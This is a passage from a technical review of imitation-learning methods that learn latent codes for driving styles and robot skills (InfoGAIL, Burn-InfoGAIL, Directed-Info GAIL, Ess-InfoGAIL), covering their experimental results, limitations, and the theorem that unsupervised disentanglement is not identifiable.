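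For the bend, the researchers also tried a code halfway between the two values, [0.5, 0.5], which never occurs in training. The car took a path between the inside and outside lanes, which suggests that the policy had learned something smoother than two stored routes. The bend is an easy test, though, because a path between the two lanes is still drivable, whereas a path halfway between passing on the left and passing on the right would run into the other car.

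### What 81.9% accuracy means

These paths show what the policy does when someone sets the code. To test whether the code also matches the human driver's choice, Li and colleagues ran Q on recorded moments of human driving and compared its predictions with the side the driver actually chose. The predictions were correct almost everywhere for *turn* and 81.9% of the time for *pass*.

This accuracy converts into bits in the same way as that of the code that was right nine times in ten. If half the demonstrations pass on each side and errors are equally common on both, the information that Q's guess gives about the side is

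1 + 0.819 log₂ 0.819 + 0.181 log₂ 0.181 ≈ 0.32 bits,

out of a possible 1 bit. The table applies the same calculation to the other methods in the comparison.

| Method | Trained with labels | Moments classified correctly | Information about the side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | no | 50% | 0 bits |
| k-means | no | 55.4% | 0.01 bits |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | no | 61.7% | 0.04 bits |
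| InfoGAIL | no | 81.9% | 0.32 bits |
| Support vector machine (SVM) | yes | 85.8% | 0.41 bits |
| Convolutional network (CNN) | yes | 90.8% | 0.56 bits |

By this measure, InfoGAIL recovers about eight times as much as PCA, the better of the two simple unsupervised methods, and a little over half as much as the supervised image network. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the unsupervised methods were scored on all 80 demonstrations, while the supervised ones were trained on 70% of them and scored on the remaining 24.

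Even the supervised network misclassifies almost one frame in ten, probably in part because a left pass and a right pass can look the same before the car starts to move across. If 20 of every 100 frames contained no clue, a perfect classifier would have to guess on those and would average only 90% accuracy. About 36 such frames would be enough to produce InfoGAIL's score, so the average doesn't show whether Q is nearly perfect once the manoeuvre is under way or makes mistakes throughout. This matters for the claim in Li and colleagues' abstract that the method can "accurately anticipate human actions", because anticipation depends on the early frames.

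The accuracy for whole drives could also be quite different from 81.9%. Suppose Q labels all 100 moments of each drive and the majority label decides. Q mislabels about 1,450 of the 8,000 moments. If those errors are spread evenly, each drive has about 18 mislabeled moments, and the vote is correct for all 80 drives. If the errors fill whole drives, around 14 drives come out wrong. In the worst case, each wrong drive has 51 mislabeled moments, just enough to lose the vote, and 28 drives come out wrong. The published figure is therefore consistent with anything from 52 to 80 correct drives.

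Kuefler and Kochenderfer (2017) use a majority vote of this kind in *Burn-In Demonstrations for Multi-Modal Imitation Learning*. In their test, where each driver's style lasted for a whole drive, InfoGAIL scored only 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Did InfoGAIL discover the factor?

According to its abstract, InfoGAIL often recovers "semantically meaningful factors of variation". On *turn* and *pass*, it recovered, without labels, a factor that people would name. This is a meaningful result, especially from camera images, where k-means did little better than chance.

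But the experiment made the factor easy to find. Li and colleagues chose two manoeuvres that can each be done in two distinct ways, or *modes*, and gave the code two values. All the demonstrations in a set show the same manoeuvre, so the side the driver takes is probably the largest difference between them. In an hour of mixed driving, the code could instead capture differences in traffic, speed, road shape or many other things. The first version of the paper, *Inferring The Latent Structure of Human Decision-Making from Raw Visual Inputs*, gives driver aggressiveness as an example of a concept the method should learn, but none of its experiments tests for it.

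All three NIPS reviewers raised some form of this concern. Two pointed out that the method requires the number of modes in advance. One of them asked what would happen on the three circles with 2, 4, 5 or 10 code values, which would have been easy to test. The third noted that the driving tests had only two latent states. One reviewer also thought the abstract overstated the result and would not call the behaviours in *turn* and *pass* different driving styles. That distinction is useful because a driver chooses a side for one manoeuvre, whereas a style would show in many manoeuvres by the same person.

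Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017) developed almost the same method at the same time in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, and they did try a code with too many values. In one test, a simulated two-joint arm learned to reach a target. The demonstrations all reached a single target in one consistent way, but the code had two values. The trained arm reached the target with either value, but took a different route for each.

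The information reward favors visible differences between codes and will produce one even where the experts had none. Hausman and colleagues present this as a way to find several solutions to a task, though they had to thin out the demonstrations first, which left the policy more freedom. It is attractive for that purpose but less so for learning about the demonstrator. If a driver had always overtaken on the left, a two-valued code might have divided the passes into wide and narrow ones, and the resulting paths could look as clearly separated as those of Li and colleagues. Q's accuracy on the human recordings is therefore better evidence of a real factor than the paths are, even at 0.32 bits.

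### Hausman and colleagues' latent intention

Hausman and colleagues call their code a latent intention, i, and derive the information reward from a different starting point. They want a policy whose actions vary widely when the intention is unknown and become predictable once it is known, so H(a | s) should be high and H(a | s, i) low. The difference is the information that the intention gives about the action in a given state. By Bayes' rule, it equals E[log p(i | s, a)] + H(i), so the policy's reward is again the log-probability that a recognition network assigns to the correct code.

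That derivation assumes that the state alone gives no information about the intention, which is false once the arm has moved towards one target. Hausman and colleagues also derive the same reward from InfoGAN's bound, which does not require this assumption, so the method is still justified.

In practice, their method differs from InfoGAIL mainly in its inputs and training setup. The policy takes joint positions and similar measurements as input instead of images. They keep the ordinary discriminator and add random noise to its inputs to stop it from becoming too accurate. They also shuffle the demonstrations into separate state-action pairs, so training never uses the order of events.

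With two or four targets and one code value per target, the arm learned to reach every target. Without the information reward, it reached only one of the two, or two of the four. A continuous code, which does not require anyone to specify the number of targets, found both targets when there were two, but only two when there were four. This is the closest that either paper comes to discovering the number of modes.

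A simulated two-legged walker learned to run forwards, run backwards and jump, each under a different code value, at close to the experts' level. Without the reward, it jumped under all three values. A humanoid with 17 joints learned to run forwards and balance nearly as well as its experts, but it ran backwards poorly. In a final test, the arm had to grasp a block and push it to a goal. One code value made the arm grasp and another made it push, and a person changed the code by hand once the arm held the block.

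One reviewer for NIPS (2017) was not very impressed that the method separated running forwards from running backwards, because the two are so different to begin with, and would have preferred several styles of walking forwards. The reviewer also noted that the grasping and pushing demonstrations were separate episodes, so the method did not have to find where one skill ends and the next begins. *Directed-Info GAIL* (2018) similarly observes that InfoGAIL's codes describe differences between trajectories from different demonstrators.

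### Wang and colleagues' trajectory encoder

In *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors*, Wang, Merel and colleagues (2017) also extend GAIL, but without an information reward. They first train a variational autoencoder on the demonstrations. Its encoder is a recurrent network that processes the sequence of states in both directions and outputs a distribution over an embedding, a vector of 20 or 30 numbers. One decoder predicts the demonstrated action from the current state and the embedding, and another predicts the next state.

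The decoder for actions is already a policy, though a fragile one, since it comes from behaviour cloning. The second stage makes it sturdier by repeating the following steps:

1. Pick a demonstration and draw an embedding for it from the encoder.
2. Run the policy with that embedding.
3. Give the discriminator the embedding along with each state and action, and train it to separate the policy's run from that particular demonstration.
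4. Update the policy with TRPO, using the discriminator's output as the reward.

Step 3 of Wang and colleagues' method replaces InfoGAIL's information reward. The discriminator in InfoGAIL, like the one in InfoGAN, does not receive the code as input. Wang and colleagues' discriminator does receive the embedding, so a policy given the embedding of a left pass would lose reward for passing on the right, however well it did so. The method also doesn't require choosing a number of categories, but it provides no simple switch between behaviors, so someone has to search the embedding for structure.

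Wang and colleagues trained their model on 1,200 ten-second demonstrations from 60 walking policies with target speeds of −1, 0, 1 and 3 metres per second. When they projected the embeddings onto a plane and coloured them by speed, the points formed clear clusters. Neighbouring points also tended to have similar gaits, even at different speeds. On a simulated robot arm, an embedding halfway between two demonstrations moved the hand to a position between their end points.

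The adversarial stage mattered most for stability. It made a simulated humanoid fall much less often and brought the walker's speed closer to that of the demonstration it was imitating. The encoder also lets the policy attempt to imitate a single new demonstration without more training, which neither the InfoGAIL paper nor Hausman and colleagues demonstrated. The NIPS 2017 reviewers liked these results, but one noted that the comparison with plain GAIL was purely qualitative and covered only one task, and another called the evaluation largely subjective.

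None of the three papers compares its method with those of the other two. Vahabpour and colleagues compared InfoGAIL with Wang and colleagues' method on six simulated walking and running tasks. The demonstrations for each task mixed two or six directions or speeds. They scored each method by its average reward after the most favourable matching of codes to behaviours, so a method does well only if it separates the behaviours and performs them.

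| Task | InfoGAIL | Wang and colleagues | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, two directions | 220.6 | −385.3 | 1068.7 |
| Ant, six directions | −14.5 | −572.9 | 1031.7 |
| Half-cheetah, two directions | 484.2 | 84.0 | 1686.0 |
| Humanoid, six directions | 1333.9 | 2285.5 | 6206.6 |
| Walker, six speeds | 947.3 | 1183.6 | 1964.6 |
| Hopper, six speeds | 1216.8 | 1065.8 | 2229.7 |

InfoGAIL did better on four tasks and Wang and colleagues' method on two, but neither got much above 60% of the expert's reward on any task. Vahabpour and colleagues' method used a simpler idea and came close to the expert on nearly every task. For each demonstration, it tries the available codes, keeps the one under which the policy best reproduces the recorded actions, and trains the policy with that code. This ties the codes to the human recordings from the first update, whereas InfoGAIL ties them to its own policy's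 runs and relies on the discriminator to make those runs resemble the recordings.

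## Lasting styles, changing sub-tasks and unequal groups, 2017–2023

InfoGAIL draws its code at random before each run, keeps it until the run ends and uses every value equally often. These choices suit short recordings of one manoeuvre better than longer, more varied driving. If a driver was already aggressive before the simulation started, a random code may contradict that behaviour. A single fixed code cannot separately represent the lane changes, turns and braking in a ten-minute drive. One way of driving may also be much more common than another, so using every value equally often may not match the data.

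### Inferring the code from past driving

Simulated traffic can be used to test self-driving cars without risking accidents, if the simulated drivers behave like real ones. A simulation can start from a recording of traffic and have a learned policy take over one of the recorded cars. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* points out that the policy should then continue in that driver's style, which a randomly chosen code cannot ensure. With four equally common styles, a random code would match the driver's style only a quarter of the time.

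Morton and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Simultaneous Policy Learning and Latent State Inference for Imitating Driver Behavior*, infer the code from the recording instead. Their model is a variational autoencoder with a recurrent encoder, which processes 50 successive states and actions in order and outputs a mean and a spread for a code z of two numbers. The policy takes the current state and z, and outputs a distribution over acceleration and turn rate. Training minimises

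−(1/T) Σ log π(a_t | s_t, z) + λ KL(q(z | s, a) ‖ p(z)),

where the sum runs over the T = 50 steps, q is the encoder's distribution and p is a bell curve centred on zero. The first term is ordinary behaviour cloning, except that the policy also receives z. Since one value of z has to help predict all 50 actions, the encoder does best to put into it whatever stays constant about the driver, such as a preferred speed. The second term is the usual VAE penalty. Morton and Kochenderfer had to keep λ well below 1, because otherwise the model gained more from matching the bell curve than from improving the policy. Nobody has to choose a number of styles, because the code is continuous.

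They tested the model on an oval track with 33 simulated cars. A standard car-following formula controlled each car's speed, with one of four settings:

| Class | Desired speed | Minimum gap | Desired time gap | Maximum acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 10 m/s | 5 m | 1.75 s | 1 m/s² |
| Tailgater | 15 m/s | 1 m | 0.25 s | 1 m/s² |
| Speeder | 30 m/s | 5 m | 1.75 s | 5 m/s² |
| Aggressive | 30 m/s | 1 m | 0.25 s | 5 m/s² |

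The four classes are combinations of two factors, speed and following distance. Desired speed also varied a little between drivers of the same class.

When Morton and Kochenderfer plotted the inferred codes, the four classes occupied largely separate regions, with a clear gap between the two fast classes and the two slow ones. They made the plot from simulations in which every car belonged to the same class, to avoid cases such as an aggressive driver having to drive slowly behind a passive one. Such cases are common in mixed traffic, so the plot shows only how well the encoder separates the styles when drivers are free to express them.

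The code also controlled the policy. The researchers chose four settings of z from the plot and started cars at about 20 m/s on an empty straight. After five seconds, the speeds were close to the desired speeds of the four classes. With another car just ahead, the policy followed it much more closely under the "aggressive" setting than under the "speeder" setting.

In a further test, the policy reproduced the speeds in 1,000 recordings more accurately than ordinary cloning or a recurrent policy without an explicit code. Part of that advantage may come from the set-up. According to the paper, the encoder processed the same recording that the policy then had to reproduce, while the recurrent policy received only the five seconds before it. Because the policy is trained by behaviour cloning, its small errors accumulate. Morton and Kochenderfer therefore ran this test only on the straights, with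 the steering fixed, and considered the policies unsuitable for simulating real driving as they stood.

### Burn-InfoGAIL and the collapse of the code

Kuefler and Kochenderfer combined the inferred code with InfoGAIL's training in a simulator. They call the method Burn-InfoGAIL, after the *burn-in demonstration*, a few seconds of expert driving that come before the policy takes over. One round of training works as follows:

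1. Pick a burn-in demonstration.
2. Run the recognition network Q on each of its state-action pairs. The code that Q predicts most often becomes the code for the run.
3. Let the policy take over where the demonstration stops, and drive with that code.
4. Train the critic to separate the policy's driving from the expert's, and train Q to recover the code from the policy's driving.
5. Adjust the policy with TRPO, as in InfoGAIL.

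In the notation used for InfoGAIL, the objective is

min_{π,Q} max_D W(π, D) + C(π, Q) − λ H(Q̄).

W is the critic's objective. C is the average of −log Q(c | s, a), which is small when Q can recover the code from the policy's driving. Q̄ is Q's distribution over codes, averaged over all the burn-in demonstrations, and H(Q̄) is its entropy, which is largest when Q uses all the codes equally often. (The published formula has different signs, under which the policy would make C larger. The accompanying explanation requires the policy to make its code predictable, as written here.)

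InfoGAIL can leave out the entropy term because its programmer fixes the distribution of the codes. In Burn-InfoGAIL, Q both assigns and predicts the codes, so it can make prediction trivial by giving every driver the same code. Suppose Q divides the drivers equally among four codes and then gives the correct code a probability of 0.9. C is then −ln 0.9, or about 0.11 nats. If Q instead assigns and predicts code 3 for every driver, C falls to 0, so without the entropy term this useless solution scores better. With λ = 1, the entropy term lowers the score of the four-way division to 0.11 − 1.39 = −1.28 and leaves the single-code solution at 0, which makes the four-way division the better solution.

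Kuefler and Kochenderfer tested this by training ten models for each setting of λ. At λ = 0, Q did put all the drivers in one class. It predicted its own codes perfectly, but the *adjusted mutual information* (AMI) between its codes and the true driver types was 0. AMI measures how well two groupings agree, corrected for chance, and equals 1 for a perfect match. At λ = 500, the codes stayed in use, and both prediction accuracy and AMI rose during training.

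The entropy term prevents this collapse, but it only requires Q to use the codes equally often. Four equal groups based on the density of surrounding traffic could also satisfy it, if Q could recover those groups from the policy's driving. The researchers also note that the term assumes the styles are equally common, as they were by design in their data.

### How well Burn-InfoGAIL found the four driver types

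The test used the same oval track and four driver types, with 960 demonstrations for training and 480 for validation. Each lasted five seconds. The scores compare each method's grouping of the validation data with the true types:

| Method | Trained with style labels | AMI |
|---|---|---|
| k-means | no | 0.00 |
| InfoGAIL | no | 0.16 |
| Morton and Kochenderfer's VAE, then k-means | no | 0.24 |
| Burn-InfoGAIL | no | 0.38 |
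| Morton and Kochenderfer's VAE, then SVM | yes | 0.22 |
| SVM on the original data | yes | 0.95 |

Burn-InfoGAIL did best among the methods trained without labels. But the SVM, trained with labels, reached 0.95, so the recordings contain nearly all the information needed to identify the driver types, most of which the unsupervised methods missed.

A code that perfectly separated the two fast types from the two slow ones, but carried no information about following distance, would provide 1 bit out of a possible 2, for an AMI of about 0.5. Burn-InfoGAIL's codes scored 0.38, so they agreed with the true types less well than a perfect measure of speed alone would have.

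The VAE followed by an SVM scored low. Even with labels, the classifier could not recover the types from the VAE's codes, although the classes had looked largely separate in Morton and Kochenderfer's plot. The difference is probably due at least partly to the traffic, which mixed all four types in the later test.

Kuefler and Kochenderfer chose the model with the highest AMI, then applied it to the validation data. Calculating AMI requires the true types, so labels influenced the choice of model, though not its training. Someone with unlabelled recordings would have to choose among the runs another way and might choose a worse one. The 0.38 is therefore closer to a best case than a typical result.

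Inferring the code did help the policy to keep driving like the expert. From 1,000 starting points, the researchers let each policy drive for 30 seconds and compared the result with the expert's driving. Burn-InfoGAIL stayed closest in speed and position for the longest time. Plain GAIL kept to the driver's style for about ten seconds, then drifted towards an average speed. The researchers also counted the share of time steps that each policy spent in trouble:

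| Method | Off the road | In collision | Driving backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn-InfoGAIL | 7.4% | 6.1% | 0% |
| InfoGAIL | 3.3% | 9.9% | 12.6% |
| GAIL | 16.5% | 5.9% | 17.7% |
| Morton and Kochenderfer's VAE | 75.6% | 2.1% | 0% |

The VAE kept to an appropriate speed almost as well as Burn-InfoGAIL, but it could not handle the bends. Its collision rate was low, probably because it spent three quarters of the time off the road, away from other cars. Burn-InfoGAIL avoided reversing and collided less than InfoGAIL, but it left the road more than twice as often. The simulated experts almost never reversed, collided or left the road, so none of the policies drove well by ordinary standards.

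To find out what the codes meant, Kuefler and Kochenderfer started the car from the same place ten times with each code. One code made it change lanes regularly and travel furthest, which they identified with aggressive driving. Another kept it closest to the start, like a passive driver. The other two fell in between, as speeders and tailgaters do, but the paper doesn't match either code to either type. Only two of the four codes were easy to name, even though they knew which four types to look for.

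The experiment also cannot show whether human drivers fall into such groups, because the researchers programmed the types themselves. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* uses recordings from a Los Angeles highway to test other extensions of GAIL, but its section on driving styles uses the simulated drivers on the oval track again. Real styles may vary continuously, or depend on the trip as much as on the person, and there are no true style labels for highway drivers with which to calculate an AMI.

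### Letting the code change during a run

A driver's style may last for a whole journey, but what the driver is doing changes every few seconds. *Directed-Info GAIL*, by Arjun Sharma, Mohit Sharma and colleagues, therefore gives the policy a new code c_t at every time step. The codes stand for sub-tasks, such as keeping in lane or changing lanes. The demonstrations have no labels showing where one sub-task ends and the next begins.

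This creates a problem for the information reward. InfoGAIL's bound on mutual information extends naturally to a sequence of codes, but the recognition network q(c_t | c_{1:t−1}, τ) then depends on the whole trajectory τ, most of which has not happened yet while the car is driving. For example, a car that slows down may be about to turn or about to stop. The full recording shows which, but the policy has to choose its next code without seeing what comes later.

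Sharma and colleagues replace mutual information with *directed information*, which allows each code to depend only on the past:

I(τ → c) = H(c) − Σ_t H(c_t | c_{1:t−1}, τ_{1:t}).

Here τ_{1:t} is the part of the trajectory up to time t. As in InfoGAN, a recognition network gives a lower bound, so the policy receives a reward of log q(c_t | c_{1:t−1}, τ_{1:t}) at each step. The same network can then choose the next code while the policy drives, because it uses only past codes and the trajectory so far.

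The method also needs a model of which sequences of codes are likely, since drawing a random code at every step would produce incoherent behaviour. It learns this model before adversarial training, by fitting a variational autoencoder to the demonstrations. The encoder predicts the current code from the current state and the previous code, and the decoder predicts the expert's action from the current state and code. Adversarial training then keeps the encoder fixed and improves only the policy in the simulator, so the division into sub-tasks comes from the expert's demonstrations.

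In the clearest test, an agent draws a circle clockwise, then retraces it anticlockwise. The demonstrations contain movement in opposite directions at every point on the circle, so the current position is not enough to predict the next action. With two code values, the method assigned one to each direction. The researchers could then reverse the order of the codes to make the agent draw the anticlockwise circle first, which never happened in the demonstrations.

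However, it found this division only with an extra penalty each time the code changed. Sharma and colleagues report that without the penalty, the model divided the drawing into semicircles, which they call a valid solution but not the intuitive one. If one code means "moving left" and the other means "moving right", the code still determines which way to go at each point. The penalty favours the division people expect because dividing by clockwise and anticlockwise needs only one change of code, while dividing by left and right needs at least three. The recordings were the same in both cases, so the researchers' assumption that sub-tasks seldom change determined which factor the code represented. They recommend such penalties to bring the result closer to human ideas of a sub-task.

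On more complex tasks, the code often changed at recognisable moments. For a simulated hopping robot and a two-legged walker, different codes corresponded to jumping, being in the air and landing, and they repeated roughly with each step. The policies also scored slightly higher than plain GAIL and much higher than the autoencoder's cloned policy. The hopper averaged 3,662, compared with 3,623 for GAIL and 499 for the cloned policy, and the walker scored 5,084, compared with 4,858 and 1,550. With eight code values instead of four on the hopper, the method found similar phases, which suggests that the number of codes need not be exactly right, though this is a single example.

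The method could identify sub-tasks that its policy failed to perform. In a task where a robot arm picks up an object and moves it to a goal, it correctly divided 500 demonstrations into picking and placing. Yet the arm repeatedly reached the object and failed to grasp it, as it did under plain GAIL. The researchers then added a cloning term that penalised differences from the expert's actions. After this change, the arm succeeded much more often with the sub-task codes than without them. The codes probably helped because the arm's surroundings look almost the same just before and just after a grasp, but the right action is different.

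*Directed-Info GAIL* relies entirely on plots and videos to judge whether the sub-tasks were sensible. It reports no score comparable to AMI, although the true division into sub-tasks was known at least for the circles.

### Groups of unequal size

InfoGAIL makes every code value equally likely, which causes problems when one way of acting dominates the data. For example, 100 overtaking recordings might contain 90 passes on the left and 10 on the right, while the code has two values. If one value meant left and the other right, half the policy's passes would be on the right, and the discriminator would penalise the excess. To match the data, one value could produce only left passes, and the other value could produce four left passes for every right pass. The code would then carry just 0.11 of the 0.47 bits needed to identify the side, so the information reward would favour using the code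 to divide up the common left passes instead.

Fu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Ess-InfoGAIL*, address this with a small number of labels and a code distribution that changes during training. They use two codes. A categorical code selects the behaviour, such as running forwards or balancing, and a continuous code allows variations within it. The method makes three changes to InfoGAIL:

- **Some labelled examples.** The recognition network trains on a few demonstrations with known behaviours, as well as on the policy's runs. This ties each value of the categorical code to a behaviour that someone has chosen.
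- **Learned frequencies.** The probability p(c) of each code value is adjustable. If the policy runs too often and jumps too rarely compared with the demonstrations, training can correct the proportions.
- **Use of the unlabelled demonstrations.** The recognition network also trains on these, to make confident predictions whose overall proportions match p(c).

Leaving out a penalty on large network weights, the term for the unlabelled demonstrations is

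−(1/N) Σ H(Q(c | s_i, a_i)) − KL(Q̄ ‖ p(c)),

which training maximises. The sum runs over N state-action pairs, and Q̄ is the average prediction. The first part rewards confident predictions. By itself, it would allow the same collapse as Burn-InfoGAIL without its entropy term, because a network that always predicts one class is perfectly confident. The second part prevents that, and does so without forcing the groups to be equal.

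Fu and colleagues tested the method on circular paths and four simulated robots, with three to six behaviours per task. They used a separately trained classifier to identify the behaviour that the policy produced under each code, then calculated the *normalised mutual information* (NMI) between the two. NMI also ranges from 0 to 1 but has no correction for chance. It also measured something different from the AMI scores for Burn-InfoGAIL, namely how reliably a code controls the policy rather than how well Q groups the experts' recordings. Averaged over the five tasks, the results were:

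| Method | Labelled demonstrations | Average NMI |
|---|---|---|
| InfoGAIL | none | 0.57 |
| InfoGAIL with learned frequencies | none | 0.57 |
| ACGAIL, a supervised variant of GAIL | all | 0.66 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL without learned frequencies | 0.5–2% | 0.75 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL without the unlabelled-data term | 0.5–2% | 0.74 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL | 0.5–2% | 0.79 |

(The version of InfoGAIL with learned frequencies also had an additional loss, adapted from an image method, that compares similar and dissimilar examples.)

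Most of the improvement seems to come from the labels. Adjusting the frequencies without labels did not improve on InfoGAIL, while Ess-InfoGAIL lost only about 0.04 when the researchers removed the learned frequencies. Ess-InfoGAIL also did better than ACGAIL, although ACGAIL had labels for all the demonstrations. Fu and colleagues suggest that the unequal data hindered ACGAIL's classifier, whereas Ess-InfoGAIL's small labelled set contained equal amounts of each behaviour.

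In another test, a robot arm had to reach six targets, and the most common target appeared up to 20 or up to 200 times as often as the rarest. As the imbalance grew across that range, the NMI of Ess-InfoGAIL fell from 0.70 to 0.63, and that of InfoGAIL fell from 0.33 to 0.29. InfoGAIL was already doing badly at the mildest imbalance tested, and it did no better with only two targets. The experiment didn't include equal groups, so it can't show how much of InfoGAIL's difficulty comes from the imbalance rather than from other features of the task.

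The labelling effort depends on the size of the dataset. For the arm, labelling 0.5% of the data meant about ten episodes per target, or 60 altogether, which a person could label in an afternoon. With the 80 overtaking recordings, ten labels for each side would cover a quarter of the data.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to specify the number of behaviours and provide examples of each. This makes the method well suited to producing known behaviours on demand. However, a match between the categorical code and a named behaviour is not evidence that the method discovered the behaviour, because training used labels to produce that match. Only the continuous code remains unsupervised, and the scores do not measure whether it represents anything people would recognise.

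### Skills without demonstrations

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, used neither demonstrations nor labels. Their method, DIAYN, rewards a policy with log q(z | s) − log p(z) for reaching states that reveal its code z, while encouraging it to act as randomly as it can. It draws codes with fixed, equal probabilities, because an earlier method that learned the probabilities soon used only a handful of codes. With no other reward, a simulated two-legged "cheetah" learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. These skills are easy to distinguish, but falling over is rarely useful, and DIAYN has no discriminator to favour behaviour that an expert would choose. In a navigation test in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025), its skills led to many different places, but none reached the goal. Eysenbach and colleagues also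 warned that a slight difference between states can make two skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully different. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, saw this happen when they trained DIAYN with continuous codes on a four-legged robot. It learned to hold different poses on the spot, since small changes in its joint angles were enough to identify the code. Park and colleagues instead reward skills for travelling far from where they started, which produces more movement but introduces its own preference. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) notes that METRA, a later method of this type, favours skills that move as fast as possible, whether or not speed is desirable.

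## Why data alone do not fix the factors, 2018–2021

Suppose that overtakes vary in side (left or right) and in speed (fast or slow), and that all four combinations are equally common. A code with two equally likely values can carry at most 1 bit of information about the overtake, and there are three ways to reach that maximum:

| Overtake | Code for side | Code for speed | Code for match |
|---|---|---|---|
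| Left, fast | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left, slow | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, fast | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, slow | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last code shows whether side and speed "match", meaning left with fast or right with slow. Few people would call this a factor. But each value of each code covers exactly half of the overtakes, so each of the three codes carries 1 bit of information about the output.

The generator can also reproduce the data in all three cases. For example, when the match code is 0, the noise determines whether the pass is fast and on the left or slow and on the right. The discriminator receives the usual mixture of overtakes, the recognition network predicts every code correctly, and InfoGAN's objective has the same value as when the code represents the side. But the match code carries 0 bits about the side and 0 bits about the speed, because each of its values includes one type of pass on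 each side and one at each speed.

Adding a second code does not determine which factors the model learns. Any two columns of the table are independent and together determine the overtake. A model with two codes therefore has three equally good solutions, not counting renamings, and only one of them separates side from speed.

Unequal frequencies would help in this example. If 80% of passes were on the left and, independently, 80% were fast, then 80% of left passes would have match code 0, compared with 20% of right passes. Side and match would no longer be independent, so a method that requires independent codes could reject that pair. This solution does not work for continuous factors, whatever their frequencies.

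### Theorem 1

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove the general result. Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be at least two factors that vary independently, with probability density p(z) = p(z₁) ⋯ p(z_d). Theorem 1 states that there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that

- f(z) has the same distribution as z, and
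- ∂f_i/∂z_j ≠ 0 for every i and j, almost everywhere.

The first condition means that the new codes f(z) are independent and have the same distribution as the original factors. The second means that changing any single factor changes all the new codes, so the codes are completely *entangled* with the factors.

If a generator G produces the data from z, a second generator can produce the same pictures with the same probabilities by applying the inverse of f to its codes and then applying G. The second generator's codes, however, are entangled. A method that receives only the pictures cannot distinguish the two generators, and a representation that is disentangled with respect to one set of codes is entangled with respect to the other.

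The easiest case to picture is a pair of codes that follow a standard bell curve, or Gaussian. Zhu and colleagues use drawings of simple rooms in which z₁ controls the colour of the wall and z₂ the colour of the floor. Rotating the codes by an angle α gives

ẑ₁ = z₁ cos α − z₂ sin α,
ẑ₂ = z₁ sin α + z₂ cos α.

Each new code has variance cos² α + sin² α = 1, as before. Their covariance is cos α sin α − sin α cos α = 0, so they are independent, because they are Gaussian. But at α = 45°, raising ẑ₁ by 1 while holding ẑ₂ fixed raises z₁ by 0.71 and lowers z₂ by 0.71. A latent traversal of ẑ₁ therefore changes the wall and the floor together.

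The proof extends this to other distributions by converting them to Gaussians and back:

1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile, which spreads every factor evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile with the value at that percentile of a standard bell curve.
3. Rotate or reflect the result, using a matrix with no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

Only step 3 mixes the factors, and it leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, so step 4 restores the original distribution. Suppose two factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have the values 0.9 and 0.5. Step 2 turns these into 1.28 and 0, a 45° rotation gives 0.91 and 0.91, and undoing step 2 gives the codes 0.82 and 0.82. If only the first factor changes, falling to 0.5, both codes fall to 0.5. Infinitely many matrices would work in step 3, so there are infinitely many such functions f.

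More data would not distinguish the two generators, because both produce the same distribution of pictures. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) contrast this with supervised learning, where simple methods such as nearest-neighbour classification approach the right answer as the data grow.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen had reached a similar conclusion in 1999 for *independent component analysis*, which tries to recover independent sources from mixtures of them, such as several voices from several microphones. The sources are identifiable if each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices and the voices are not Gaussian, but generally not if the mixing can be nonlinear. Locatello and colleagues consider the main novelty of their own theorem to be that it explicitly constructs completely entangled codes.

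### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 shows that no method works for every possible generator. A method may still find the factors in real data if the data have structure it can exploit. To do so, it needs an *inductive bias*, an assumption that favours some solutions over others, and that assumption has to suit the data. In the driving example, a preference for codes that each alter a single visible property would select side and speed. A preference for codes that are easy to compute from the steering signal might select only side.

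Some biases come from design details chosen for other reasons. Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, draw on a 2019 analysis by Rolinek and colleagues to explain why variational autoencoders (VAEs) often separate factors, although their stated objective permits any rotation of the codes. A VAE's encoder normally adds noise to each code dimension separately. With a strong penalty, training also switches off the dimensions that contribute little. Together, these effects make the decoder behave like principal component analysis near each example. Different codes change the picture in perpendicular directions, which differ in how much they alter the pixels.

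This bias works well when the factors change the pixels by different amounts, as when moving a shape usually changes more pixels than resizing it. It would presumably help less with two factors that change the picture equally, because principal component analysis cannot distinguish between directions of equal variance. The number of pixels a factor affects also does not indicate how much it matters to a driver, since a brake light covers very few pixels.

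### Scores that need the true factors

A latent traversal can reveal that a model has failed, but Kim and Mnih consider traversals too subjective and slow for comparing methods, since someone would have to inspect many pictures from many runs. Researchers therefore test on artificial data whose true factors they know. A common choice is dSprites, also called 2D Shapes, a set of 737,280 small pictures showing every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 orientations and 32 positions along each axis. Four scores are widely used, and a perfect model gets 1 on each.

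The *BetaVAE score* uses pairs of pictures that share one factor, such as size, and differ randomly in the others. The encoder turns both pictures into codes, and a simple classifier predicts the shared factor from the differences between the codes, averaged over many pairs. The score is the classifier's accuracy. Kim and Mnih found that a model can score 100% while ignoring a factor entirely, and they show one that did so with orientation. If every code differs within the pairs, the shared factor must be the missing one, so the classifier can still identify it.

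Kim and Mnih's *FactorVAE score* fixes this flaw. It takes a batch of pictures that share one factor, divides each code by its usual spread, and finds the code that varies least within the batch. In a disentangled model, that code should always be the same one for a given factor. A majority vote links each code to a factor, and the score is the fraction of batches for which the link is correct.

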